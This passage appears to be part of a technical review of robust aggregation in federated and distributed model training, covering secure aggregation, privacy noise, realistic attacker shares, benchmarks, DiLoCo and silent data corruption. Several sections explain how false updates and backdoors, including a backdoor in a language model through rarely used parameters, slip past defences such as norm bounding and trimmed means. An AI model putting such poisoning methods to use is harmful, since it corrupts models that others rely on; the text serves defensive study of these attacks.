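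The result depends on reducing the learning rate as K rises, so that a client moves about as far in a round as before. In the earlier example with two honest clients at w = 3, a second step at a learning rate of 0.1 widened the range of their updates from ±0.3 to −0.57 and +0.51. Two steps at a rate of 0.05 give −0.29 and +0.28, almost the same range as one step at 0.1. Drift still adds an error, but with suitable learning rates this error fades over many rounds.

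The two analyses are consistent because both give upper bounds on the error, and an upper bound can grow with K even if the error does not.

Local steps therefore partly replace momentum for phones that take part only once. Averaging 199 local gradients reduces the noise as much as momentum does at β = 0.99, and the phone doesn't have to store anything between rounds. However, the phone must do more computation, and a phone with little data soon runs out of fresh examples.

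The experiments mostly agree that more local steps help against Byzantine attacks. Allouah and colleagues raised the number of local steps, K, from 5 to 35 while lowering the learning rate in proportion, and accuracy under the stronger attacks improved on both handwritten characters and CIFAR-10. Fang and colleagues also found lower error rates with more local steps, though their attack still raised the error by more than 30% at ten steps.

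The experiments of Li and colleagues show both effects. On randomly divided CIFAR-10 images, the *A Little Is Enough* attack, which hides in gradient noise, reduced the median's accuracy to the level of guessing under FedSGD. Under FedAvg with 50 local steps, the median reached 76.5% against the same attack. On unevenly divided images with no attacker, plain averaging reached only 63.4% with FedAvg, compared with 81.2% with FedSGD. Li and colleagues used the same initial learning rate for both algorithms, so client models moved much further per round under FedAvg. FedAvg also ran for only a tenth as many rounds.

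### Which hospitals lose accuracy

Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that a server that filters out unusual updates may discard minority perspectives. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured who loses when only a few hospitals train together. The study used heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions and skin lesion records from six centres, and kept the natural divisions between them. Earlier tests had mostly split standard datasets artificially among 20 to 100 clients.

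Many of the usual defences do not work in a group as small as four hospitals. Krum needs five clients to tolerate one attacker, and Bulyan needs seven. With four clients and f = 1, the trimmed mean is the same as the median. Averaging the clients in buckets of two would leave only two averages, and one attacker could spoil one of them.

Without an attacker, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centered clipping all gave the least influence to hospitals with unusual updates, which are not always the small ones. On the heart data, the hospital with the least influence was the smallest, in Switzerland, with 30 training patients. Its influence under the median was about half of an equal share. Even so, the median raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital to 69.8%, from 66.6% with unweighted averaging.

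On the skin data, the largest centre, which holds 53% of the images, was the unusual one, and the median again gave it about half of an equal share. The smallest centre's accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6% with averaging to 91.3% with the geometric median. Overall, however, the robust rules were less accurate than averaging here. Averaging scored 49.6% on a measure that counts every type of lesion equally, compared with 44.3% for the median and 23.2% for Krum.

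Weighting hospitals by their number of patients to restore the largest centre's influence can give that centre complete control. A weighted median is the value at which the running total of the weights passes one half, so a centre with 53% of the weight always determines it, and if that centre is Byzantine, the attacker chooses the model. The other five centres had almost no influence, and accuracy at one of them fell from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1% under the weighted median. The five would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the collaboration.

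Malkani also retrained without the attacking hospital to separate the damage done by its false updates from the loss of its honest data. When the largest skin centre attacked, losing its data lowered the unweighted median's score by 7.5 points, and its false updates lowered it by another 3.8. Under the weighted median, the false updates lowered the score by 25.1 points. On the heart data, nearly all of the unweighted median's drop came from the missing patients. No aggregation rule can recover what an attacking hospital's honest data would have contributed.

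Average accuracy can hide an attack that harms a minority of clients. On the heart data, an attacker that shifted every parameter by one standard deviation barely affected the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points under the median.

Malkani recommends counting each hospital equally when selecting or trimming updates, then weighting only those that remain. The alternative is unweighted centered clipping, which, without an attacker, lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on the cancer and skin data and improved it on the heart data. Its bias matters less with one attacker among four or six hospitals than in the harsher cases that Wang and colleagues studied. But when the largest breast-cancer region attacked, false updates lowered accuracy by 8.7 points with clipping, compared with 3.6 with the median. All these results come from simple linear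 models, some tested on very few patients, so the ranking of the rules may change with larger networks.

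## Robust aggregation in deployed federated systems, 2017 to 2026

Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean all compare clients' updates with one another, so the server has to read each update separately. Secure aggregation, which Bonawitz and other researchers at Google published in 2017, prevents the server from doing this. An operator that wants both protections must compare updates without seeing them individually, and it may reasonably ask whether attackers are common enough to justify the effort.

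### How secure aggregation hides an update

Clients disguise their updates with random numbers, called masks, that cancel when the server adds the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and 1 and work modulo 100 (keeping only the remainder after division by 100). A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 75, and B and C share 20. If the first client in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it, the server receives 18, 85 and 6. These add up to 9 modulo 100, which is the sum of the original updates.

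| Client | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 40 + 75 = 118 | 18 |
| B | 5 − 40 + 20 = −15 | 85 |
| C | 1 − 75 − 20 = −94 | 6 |

The three numbers add up to 109, or 9 modulo 100, which is the sum of the true updates. Each number on its own looks random. In a real system, the clients first round their parameters to whole numbers, and each pair expands a shared secret into a mask as long as the model. The version in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) works modulo 2³², so each masked parameter takes four bytes.

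When a client drops out, the masks it shares with other clients no longer cancel. If C disappears before sending anything, the server gets 18 + 85 = 103, or 3 modulo 100, when the correct sum for A and B is 8. To prepare for this, every client gives the others encrypted shares of its secret key, and a large enough group of them can rebuild it. The server then recomputes C's masks, 75 and 20, and subtracts them from 103 to get 8.

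This repair lets the server remove the masks and read C's update if C was merely slow and its 6 arrives late. Each client therefore adds a second, individual mask. The other clients help the server remove the shared masks of a client that dropped out, or the individual mask of one that finished, but never both for the same client.

The original secure aggregation protocol takes five rounds of messages, according to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022). The number of key exchanges grows with the square of the number of clients, and *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022) describes this as too much overhead for very large groups. A round with 500 phones has 124,750 pairs of phones.

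Secure aggregation hides a false update as effectively as an honest one, as *SAFELearning* (2021) points out. If C is Byzantine and wants the sum to be 60, it replaces its update with 52 and sends 57 instead of 6. The server cannot detect the change because both numbers look random. Applying a robust rule to the masked numbers does not help either. The median of 6, 18 and 85 is 18, while the median update is 3.

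### Comparing updates that the server cannot read

One compromise is bucketing, which hides each client in a small group. Zhu, Wang and colleagues note in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (2022) that bucketing combines naturally with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the average of each group.

Larger groups give more privacy but less robustness, since one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. If 1% of clients are Byzantine, about 10% of groups of ten contain an attacker, compared with 39% of groups of 50 and 63% of groups of 100. With groups of 100, most of the averages passed to the robust rule are therefore false. Small groups also protect privacy only if the server has no accomplices among the clients. In a group of five, a server that controls four clients can subtract their updates and read the fifth. Zhu and colleagues assume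 no such collusion.

Other systems compute part of the rule cryptographically. Krum needs only the distances between updates, so in the BREA system the clients compute those distances jointly, and the server uses them to finish Multi-Krum. The server never sees an update, but it learns which clients have similar updates, as Touat, Sabater and colleagues explain in *GISKARD* (2026). Another system, Sable, computes a trimmed mean on encrypted values, but it needs one powerful server that follows the protocol. Nearly every robust rule depends on sorting and comparing numbers, which are among the most computationally demanding operations under encryption.

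Limiting the length of each update does not require comparing clients. Under secure aggregation, a client could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the server that its hidden update is short enough without revealing anything else about it. EIFFeL and DP-BREM+ build checks on individual updates into secure aggregation. Each client's communication in DP-BREM+ grows with model size, the number of clients and the number of attackers the protocol must tolerate, so Touat and colleagues consider the protocol suitable only for training among organisations.

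An operator could also run an ordinary robust rule inside trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the operator cannot read. The clients would then have to trust the chip's maker.

### A median from yes-or-no answers

Touat and colleagues designed Giskard to compute a median without sorting encrypted values. It has no central server. Participants search for each parameter's median by asking one another whether their values are at most some number p and counting the yes answers.

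Suppose the seven earlier values, −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, are known to lie between −16 and 16. Each participant is first asked whether its value is at most 0. Only two answer yes, and the median is the fourth-smallest value, so it must be above 0. All seven answer yes for 8, so the median lies between 0 and 8. Each question halves the range, and after nine questions it runs from 0.875 to 0.9375. The midpoint, 0.906, is close to the true median of 0.9.

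Each participant makes the comparison on its own device, which takes almost no computation, and splits its answer b (1 for yes, 0 for no) into secret shares for a small committee. The committee checks that b(1 − b) is zero, which is true only of 0 and 1, and counts any other answer as 0. A Byzantine participant that lies can therefore change the count by at most one. The committees form a tree and pass their hidden totals upwards, and the top committee reveals only the overall count, with some noise added for privacy. The cryptography requires f < n/4, although the median itself would tolerate any f below n/2.

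Spreading the work over many committees makes the amount of data the busiest participant sends and receives grow slowly with the number of participants. Touat and colleagues calculated that, with 10% of participants Byzantine, this amount would be 392 GB among a thousand participants and 1.99 TB among a million. With a single committee and a million participants, the busiest members would send and receive more than a hundred times as much.

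These figures are for a single parameter and a search of ten questions. A connection of one gigabit per second would need about 52 minutes to move 392 GB. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so even the network of almost 5 million parameters that McMahan and colleagues trained in 2017 would require far too much. At a million participants, generating the privacy noise accounts for nearly 90% of the traffic. A more efficient way to generate it would reduce traffic substantially, but not nearly enough for a neural network.

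Giskard also inherits the median's loss of accuracy when participants' data differ. Touat and colleagues tested the rule without encryption on MNIST, with 25 of 100 participants Byzantine and using the *Fall of Empires* attack. Accuracy was 97% when the participants' data were nearly alike, but fell to 18% when about half the participants had at least three-quarters of their images from one class. A newer rule called CAF still reached 97% in the second case, but it requires repeated calculations that are too computationally demanding to perform under encryption.

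### Privacy noise gives attackers room

The finished model can reveal something about the training data even when individual updates are hidden. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training. In the usual definition, adding or removing one training example may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

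To achieve this, a client shortens its update to a maximum length τ and adds Gaussian noise. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, used noise with the standard deviation

(τ/ε) · √(T · ln(1/δ))

in every coordinate, where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 13τ per coordinate, although the entire update is at most τ long. Averaging over many clients and rounds removes much of the noise, but a robust rule has to judge the vectors before averaging them. By the κ inequality, its permitted error grows with the spread of the honest vectors, which now consists almost entirely of noise. An attacker can hide in this noise just as it hides in the noise of small minibatches.

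Worker momentum does not solve the problem by itself, because the client adds the privacy noise after computing its running average. Islamov and colleagues therefore average twice, in an algorithm they call Byz-Clip21-SGD2M:

1. Each client updates a running average of its gradients.
2. It subtracts its record of what it has already communicated, shortens the difference to length τ, adds noise and sends the result.
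3. The server keeps a separate record for every client and adds only a small fraction of each noisy difference to it, so the noise partly cancels over many rounds.
4. The server applies a robust rule to these records and uses the output as the gradient.

Islamov and colleagues proved a bound on the final gradient that grows with

R = (√d/ε) · (1/√(n − f) + √κ) + √κ,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The term 1/√(n − f) comes from privacy noise alone and shrinks as more honest clients join. The √κ beside it comes from noise and attackers together, and more clients do not reduce it. For the trimmed mean with 100 clients and f = 10, κ is 0.84, so the privacy part of R is about ten times as large as it would be with no attackers to guard against. With 10,000 clients and the same share of attackers, it is about 93 times as large. Islamov and colleagues note that a known lower limit for strongly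 convex losses has a similar form, which suggests that better analysis would not remove the penalty.

The main advance is a proof combining privacy with robustness that doesn't require gradients of limited length. Most earlier proofs did, which rules out even the loss w²/2, because its gradient, w, grows without bound. The new proof works with any aggregation rule that satisfies the κ inequality.

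In small experiments, Islamov and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST with 20 honest clients. Their algorithm matched or beat two alternatives at privacy budgets from ε = 3 to 23, but their privacy theorem assumes an ε below 1, so it doesn't cover those budgets. The method also needs the same clients in every round, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

The noise does less harm if participants add it after combining their updates, as in Giskard's noisy counts. Touat and colleagues simulated this on handwritten characters with 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine. Under the *Fall of Empires* attack with ε = 100, a very weak privacy guarantee, Giskard's accuracy was 63.1%. When each participant added its own noise, accuracy was 16.0% with CAF and about 10% with the median.

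### How many clients an attacker can hold

Robust aggregation is worthwhile only if attackers control enough clients to affect the model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), two of whose four authors worked at Google, argued that attackers usually do not. It also reported that plain averaging was then the only aggregation rule that federated applications used in practice, citing Google's Gboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank.

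Researchers studying attacks commonly assumed that a fifth or more of the clients were Byzantine. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at around $25 each and break into their software, or rent or build a network of infected phones and keep it hidden. The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with every change in the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with this much access could make more money by stealing passwords.

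"Back to the Drawing Board" treats 0.01% as a realistic upper limit for the share of clients that send false updates, and 0.1% for the share that only poison their data, which is easier to do. Its simulations used 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with the server drawing 25 to 50 per round. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with plain averaging fell from 86.6% to 82.9% when 0.01% of clients sent false updates, and to 85.1% when 0.1% poisoned their data. The paper reports inconsistent losses for handwritten characters. The introduction gives 10 points for false updates and 2 for poisoned data, while the results section gives about 2 and 5, respectively.

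Norm bounding did better and added almost no computation. The server shortens any update longer than a limit τ to that length and then averages as usual, which is equivalent to centered clipping around zero. With up to 1% of clients compromised, accuracy generally fell by less than one point, about as little as with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a test over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm bounding and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

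The more elaborate rules can reduce accuracy and add computation even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 divided unevenly among 1,000 clients, norm bounding and the trimmed mean matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the coordinate-wise median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Krum and its variants also compare every pair of updates, which means 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 phones.

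Shejwalkar and colleagues recommended limiting how much data each client may contribute, which protected well against poisoned data. For training among organisations, they argued that false updates are unlikely because banks and hospitals have contracts, professional security and a lot to lose. This argument relies on the organisations' motives, which would not protect the model if one of four hospitals were compromised anyway.

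### Reasons to prepare for more attackers

Plain averaging is harder to justify than norm bounding, because one Byzantine client taking part in one round is enough to destroy the model. If 0.01% of clients are Byzantine and the server draws 50 per round, an attacker takes part in one round in 200 on average. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that at least one attacker takes part is above 99%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the model's highest accuracy in any round, so a model that was accurate in round 299 and ruined in round 300 would still score well. An operator that tests every new model could return to the last good one, but it would have to keep doing so. Larger rounds make this harder because they are more likely to include an attacker. With 5,000 phones per round, an attacker takes part in 39% of rounds.

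The limits of 0.01% and 0.1% come from surveys and discussions with experts, and nobody has measured the true shares. At $25 a phone, 0.01% of a billion installations would cost $2.5 million, which some companies and many governments could afford. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator has already stopped attackers from creating fake clients.

Setting a lower limit for false updates than for poisoned data matters only if poisoned data are much less harmful. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that they are, because no data can produce some gradients. For example, the gradient of max(x, y) with respect to each input is always 0 or 1, but an attacker who writes the update can report any value. However, Farhadkhani and colleagues' equivalence theorem shows that, for some convex problems with personal models, poisoned data can steer the shared model to the same place as false gradients.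 In such systems, ten times as many clients as the lower limit allows could mount an attack as strong as false updates.

Islamov and colleagues concede that the all-knowing attackers in robustness proofs are often unrealistic. They defend the assumption by arguing that a method that withstands such attackers also withstands weaker ones. But a server that allows for many attackers must also distrust more of its unusual honest clients in every round.

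Norm bounding is also harder to deploy under secure aggregation, because the server cannot measure the norm of an individual update. The app on the phone can clip the update instead, which is enough against poisoned data, but an attacker who has modified the app will skip that step. The operator then needs a proof that each update is within the bound, or some other check, which adds overhead to an otherwise lightweight defence.

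### Newer attacks and a larger benchmark

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two image datasets, in 2,040 settings overall. All clients took part in every round, so client sampling did not help the defences. The table shows average results for plain averaging and six defences. FLTrust has an advantage because it compares clients' updates with one the server computes from clean data. The last column covers attacks that try to cause particular mistakes, such as backdoors, and lower numbers are better there.

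| Rule | MNIST accuracy under false updates | CIFAR-10 accuracy under false updates | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

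Norm bounding performs well in the two accuracy columns, which supports the findings of Shejwalkar and colleagues. On MNIST it did better than every classical robust rule in the table. Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than no defence on that dataset, partly because the averages include attacks that exploit differences between clients. Zhang and colleagues found almost no defence reliable when the clients' data differed.

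Rankings like this depend on which attacks researchers include. Zhang and colleagues recommended several defences, including FLAME, which groups updates by direction, shortens them and adds noise. The attack in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) then lowered the MNIST accuracy of a model trained with FLAME by 79 points, from 93%. The compromised clients do not communicate with one another or need to know which rule the server applies, and each uses only the information on its own device.

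With 20% of clients compromised, the clustering rule of Li and colleagues lost 80 points on MNIST under the attack. The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lost only 12 to 15 points, and FLTrust lost 7. The older rules sometimes did worse, and the trimmed mean lost 51 points on CIFAR-10. In a simulation with 50,000 clients, of which the server drew 500 per round, the attack also did more damage than competing attacks.

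Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is safe enough. Their point about coordination is good, because much of the cost that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe comes from running a network of infected phones. Malware that acts alone on each phone avoids part of that cost and is harder to detect. But 20% is 2,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false updates. Even at 5%, where the attack still broke five defences, an attacker would need 50 million of Gboard's billion installations. Mouri and colleagues cite past malware campaigns to show that silent infection is possible, but they give no evidence that it could reach so many participants. Their main comparison also omits norm bounding on its own, which is the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend.

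Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust for operators who have a small trusted dataset. For those who don't, they recommend Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. FLTrust is sensitive to the choice of trusted dataset. In their tests on customer purchase records, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the classes in the trusted data were much less balanced.

### Why backdoors get through

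Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy. An attacker planting a backdoor wants overall accuracy to stay high so that nobody looks for the fault. The model might read ordinary road signs correctly but mistake a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed limit sign. In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can train a model on its normal task and a backdoor together, keep it similar to honest models, and enlarge the update so that the backdoor survives averaging.

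Robust rules limit how far the server's vector can be from the honest mean, but a small change in the parameters can still alter what the model does with rare inputs. Suppose a language model has one parameter for a word that no honest user types. Honest clients' updates are then zero in that coordinate. Under norm bounding, an attacker can send an update of norm τ that changes only this parameter. If the attacker is one of 50 clients in a round, the parameter moves by τ/50, and no honest client moves it back. Accuracy on ordinary text stays the same however many rounds the attacker joins.

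The median would block this attack, since nearly every client sends a zero. But in a deep network, most parameters affect many inputs, and honest clients send different values for them. Baruch and colleagues had already exploited those differences in 2019 to plant backdoors in models defended by the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

The benchmark shows the same difference between the two defences. Norm bounding reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on MNIST only from 76.7% to 75.6%, while the median reduced it to 42.4%. Attacks still succeeded 69.2% of the time against the trimmed mean, although it should also ignore a few isolated values. Krum reduced the rate to 29.1%, but it has to compare individual updates, so an operator that uses secure aggregation cannot simply switch to it.

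## Federated methods return to large-scale model training, 2020 to 2026

McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging for phones that could rarely exchange data with a server. By 2023, organisations training language models faced a similar constraint. Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, so it needs thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them. Several small clusters are easier to find than one large one. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) used a form of federated averaging to train one model across several clusters.

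### Federated averaging between clusters

Each of DiLoCo's n workers is a whole cluster, with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. One round goes as follows:

1. Worker i copies the shared parameters w and trains for K local steps, typically 500, which gives wᵢ.
2. It sends the change Δᵢ = wᵢ − w, the pseudo-gradient.
3. The system averages the n changes into Δ̄.
4. It adds Δ̄ to a running total m of past changes and updates the shared model:

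m ← βm + Δ̄

w ← w + α(Δ̄ + βm)

The update in step 4 is Nesterov momentum with learning rate α. With α = 1 and β = 0, it becomes w ← w + Δ̄, which is FedAvg with equal weights. If each worker also takes only one step of plain SGD, the method is distributed SGD. In practice, the local steps use AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models that adapts the step size for each parameter. Federated learning researchers had already proposed, in 2019 and 2021, separate optimisers for the local steps and the server's step.

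Outer momentum makes training faster but does not remove the error caused by differences in the data. In the earlier example with two clients and two local SGD steps, outer momentum with α = 1 and β = 0.5 moves w from 0 to 2.51 in two rounds, while FedAvg reaches 1.68. Both methods settle at about 2.91 instead of the true minimum at 3, because the server stops moving w only when the average change is zero.

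Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on web text with eight workers and a 150-million-parameter model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for eight workers that exchanged gradients at every step. It also communicated 500 times less than they did. Training on one worker for eight times as long gave 14.72. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Plain FedAvg averaging in step 4 performed poorly, so the outer momentum mattered.

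In another experiment, each worker trained on a different cluster of similar texts instead of a random share. The final perplexity was about the same, at 15.02 with clusters and 15.08 with random shares. This is encouraging, but web pages may differ less between clusters than patients do between hospitals.

DiLoCo still averages the workers' updates, so one worker can set Δ̄ to anything. Momentum also carries a false update into later rounds. If a worker shifts Δ̄ by s in one round, the shared model eventually moves by αs/(1 − β), unless later honest updates correct it. With β = 0.9, that is ten times as far as without momentum. This is a small concern when one company owns every cluster, as Douillard and colleagues assumed.

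### Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo still waits for every worker at the end of each round. In April 2026, a team at Google removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They had very large systems in mind. If each chip fails once a year, a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

The workers, here called learners, train continuously. A central server collects the model from them in 24 fragments, one per step, so it updates each fragment every 24 steps. It needs updates from only a quorum, a minimum number of learners, which was one in most experiments. If there is time before the next step, it waits for a short grace window so slower learners can contribute. Missing learners get zero weight, and those that return catch up from the server or another learner.

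In a test with eight learners on two kinds of chip, the chips did useful work 84% of the time when the system waited for all eight learners. A quorum of one raised this to 100%, but the average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tasks and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tasks. Adding the grace window raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 without reducing the time spent on useful work.

The main experiment trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team simulated chip failures because it had thousands of chips, not millions. The baseline was ordinary synchronous training that can continue on fewer chips after a failure.

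| | Synchronous baseline | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Useful chip time, 150,000 simulated chips | 88% | 98% |
| Useful chip time, 1.2 million simulated chips | 58% | 88% |
| Average text score, 1.2 million | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Average image score, 1.2 million | 59.4 | 58.6 |

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model using eight learners in different parts of the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre.

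Decoupled DiLoCo combines both lines of work. Its central server follows DistBelief's parameter-server design, and the Google team compare its quorum to the practice of selecting more phones than a federated round needs. Their listed advisors include Jeff Dean, the DistBelief paper's first author, and Brendan McMahan and Daniel Ramage, who co-wrote the FedAvg paper. An earlier study of DiLoCo, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), also thanks McMahan and Ramage for their guidance.

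### Missing updates and false updates

The quorum and the grace window handle late or missing updates, but neither checks whether an update is correct. The server weights each learner by its reported token count multiplied by its tokens per step, so a learner that doubles its claimed tokens gets four times the weight. With a quorum of one, a single learner may be the only contributor to a fragment.

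One part of the design limits false updates, although the team added it for another reason. They found that different learners' updates are nearly perpendicular, so a plain average gets shorter as more learners join. For most of the model, the server therefore averages the updates' lengths and directions separately, then multiplies the two results.

Suppose eight learners have equal weight and the honest directions are perpendicular. Seven honest directions, each of length 1, add up to a vector of length √7, or about 2.6. One false learner can subtract at most 1 from this, so it cannot reverse the step. Three false learners can, because they can subtract up to 3 and the five honest directions add up to only √5, or about 2.2. But a single learner can make the average length arbitrarily large and ruin the model with an enormous step. The server also uses a plain average for the embedding, the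 table of vectors that represent tokens, so one learner can set that part to anything.

Replacing the average with a robust rule would not necessarily solve the problem. With seven honest updates of length 1, again perpendicular, and one false update, the honest mean has a length of 0.38. By the κ inequality, the trimmed mean's error can be as large as 1.0, more than twice the length of the honest mean it estimates. The rule may do much better in practice, but its guarantee does not ensure that the server's step points in the right direction.

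### Chips that miscalculate

Even when a company owns all its machines, some may send false values because of silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The first Byzantine SGD research considered a similar hardware fault. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the causes are usually hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use. The study found that the parameters can drift away from those of a healthy machine while the training loss stays similar, so an operator watching only the loss could miss the fault.

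Other errors are easier to notice. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) observed invalid numbers spreading through a model, brief spikes in the loss, and lasting changes to the parameters. They developed a lightweight test for suspicious updates and recomputed the latest training step whenever the test flagged one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

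The effect of an error depends on where it occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into two models with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Faults that occurred while a model was making predictions did lasting harm in the calculations of how strongly each token attends to the others. For faults during gradient computation, the gradients' exponents mattered much more than the location.

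Chips store a number as a fraction multiplied by two raised to an exponent. In a common 16-bit format, one wrong bit in the exponent can turn 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶, while a wrong bit at the end of the fraction changes the number by less than 1%. Xia and colleagues repeated the vulnerable attention calculations, monitored the signal passing through the network and rescaled the gradients according to their exponents. Training then stayed close to a fault-free run and took 1.65% to 6.76% longer.

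These defences add far less overhead than DRACO's repeated computation. They are designed to detect accidental faults under an honest operator, so they need not withstand a worker that falsifies its check results. They may also catch errors that robust aggregation would miss, because a fault too small to affect the loss could easily fall within the normal variation between workers.

### Recomputing strangers' gradients

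Some training runs accept computers that the organiser does not own. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol for small groups and volunteers who pool their computers to train on public data. No participant has to trust a central server. Each step works like this:

1. A public random seed determines each participant's minibatch, so anyone can recompute its gradient.
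2. Each participant computes its gradient, divides it into n parts and publishes a hash of each part. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
3. It sends one part to each participant. Participant j combines everyone's part j by centered clipping, which limits the pull of distant vectors, and returns the result.
4. The participants jointly draw a random number that nobody can predict. It selects a few validators and assigns each of them another participant's gradient to recompute.
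5. If a validator reports a false gradient, everyone recomputes it. They ban the accused participant if the report is true and the validator if it is false.

Clipping limits the damage an attacker can do in one step, and random checks make repeated attacks risky. If validators check 5 of 100 participants after each step, an attacker who cheats in 100 steps has about a 0.6% chance of avoiding every check. Even if half the validators are accomplices who stay silent, the chance of never being checked by an honest validator is only about 8%.

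A participant could also cheat when it combines the parts. Centered clipping makes this easy to check, because the differences from the correct answer add up to zero after clipping. In the earlier seven-value example, clipping at 0.5 settles at 0.80. The clipped differences from 0.80 are −0.5, −0.5, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to zero. If the aggregator reported 1.0 instead, the clipped differences would add up to −0.9.

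Each participant publishes a single number, the dot product of its clipped difference and a shared random vector, because sending everyone the full differences would take too much communication. These numbers must add up to zero. The aggregator must publish a hash of its answer before anyone knows the random vector, so it cannot design an error that the test would miss.

In the protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues, each participant exchanges about as much data as in efficient ordinary averaging, plus short messages whose total grows with the square of the number of participants. They tested it on image classification and on training the language model ALBERT-large with almost half the participants malicious. They also proposed a heuristic for admitting strangers during training, designed to resist attackers with limited computing power.

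Like DRACO, the protocol catches false gradients by recomputing them, but it checks only a random sample. Federated learning had ruled out recomputation, which becomes possible again when volunteers train on public text because they can all read the whole dataset.

### Covenant-72B and open participation

INTELLECT-1, a language model from 2024, was trained over the internet with DiLoCo, but only approved participants could join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a much larger run that was open to anyone with suitable hardware. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are high-end data-centre chips. The table's figures for both runs come from that paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

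| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | about 1.1 trillion |
| Who could take part | Approved participants | Anyone |
| Contributors at one time | Up to 14 | Up to 20, on average 16.9 |
| Local steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Training time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Exchange time per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
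| MMLU | 32.7% | 67.1% |

At least 70 different participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run. The model scored slightly higher on MMLU than LLaMA-2-70B (65.6%) but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% compared with 84.3%). Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B in its own clusters in 2023 on nearly twice as many tokens. The datasets and training recipes also differed, so these scores do not isolate the effect of open participation.

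The short exchange time came from SparseLoCo, a compressed relative of DiLoCo. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. SparseLoCo divides each update into blocks of 4,096 entries. For Covenant-72B, each participant sent only the 64 largest entries of a block and kept the rest to add to its next update. Each entry sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. A block therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072 at 32-bit precision, which is the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report.

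The saved entries partly replace DiLoCo's outer momentum, because they carry past changes into later rounds. In tests with a 512-million-parameter model, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 while sending 3% of the entries. DiLoCo reached 2.76 with complete updates, and exchanging full gradients at every step gave 2.69.

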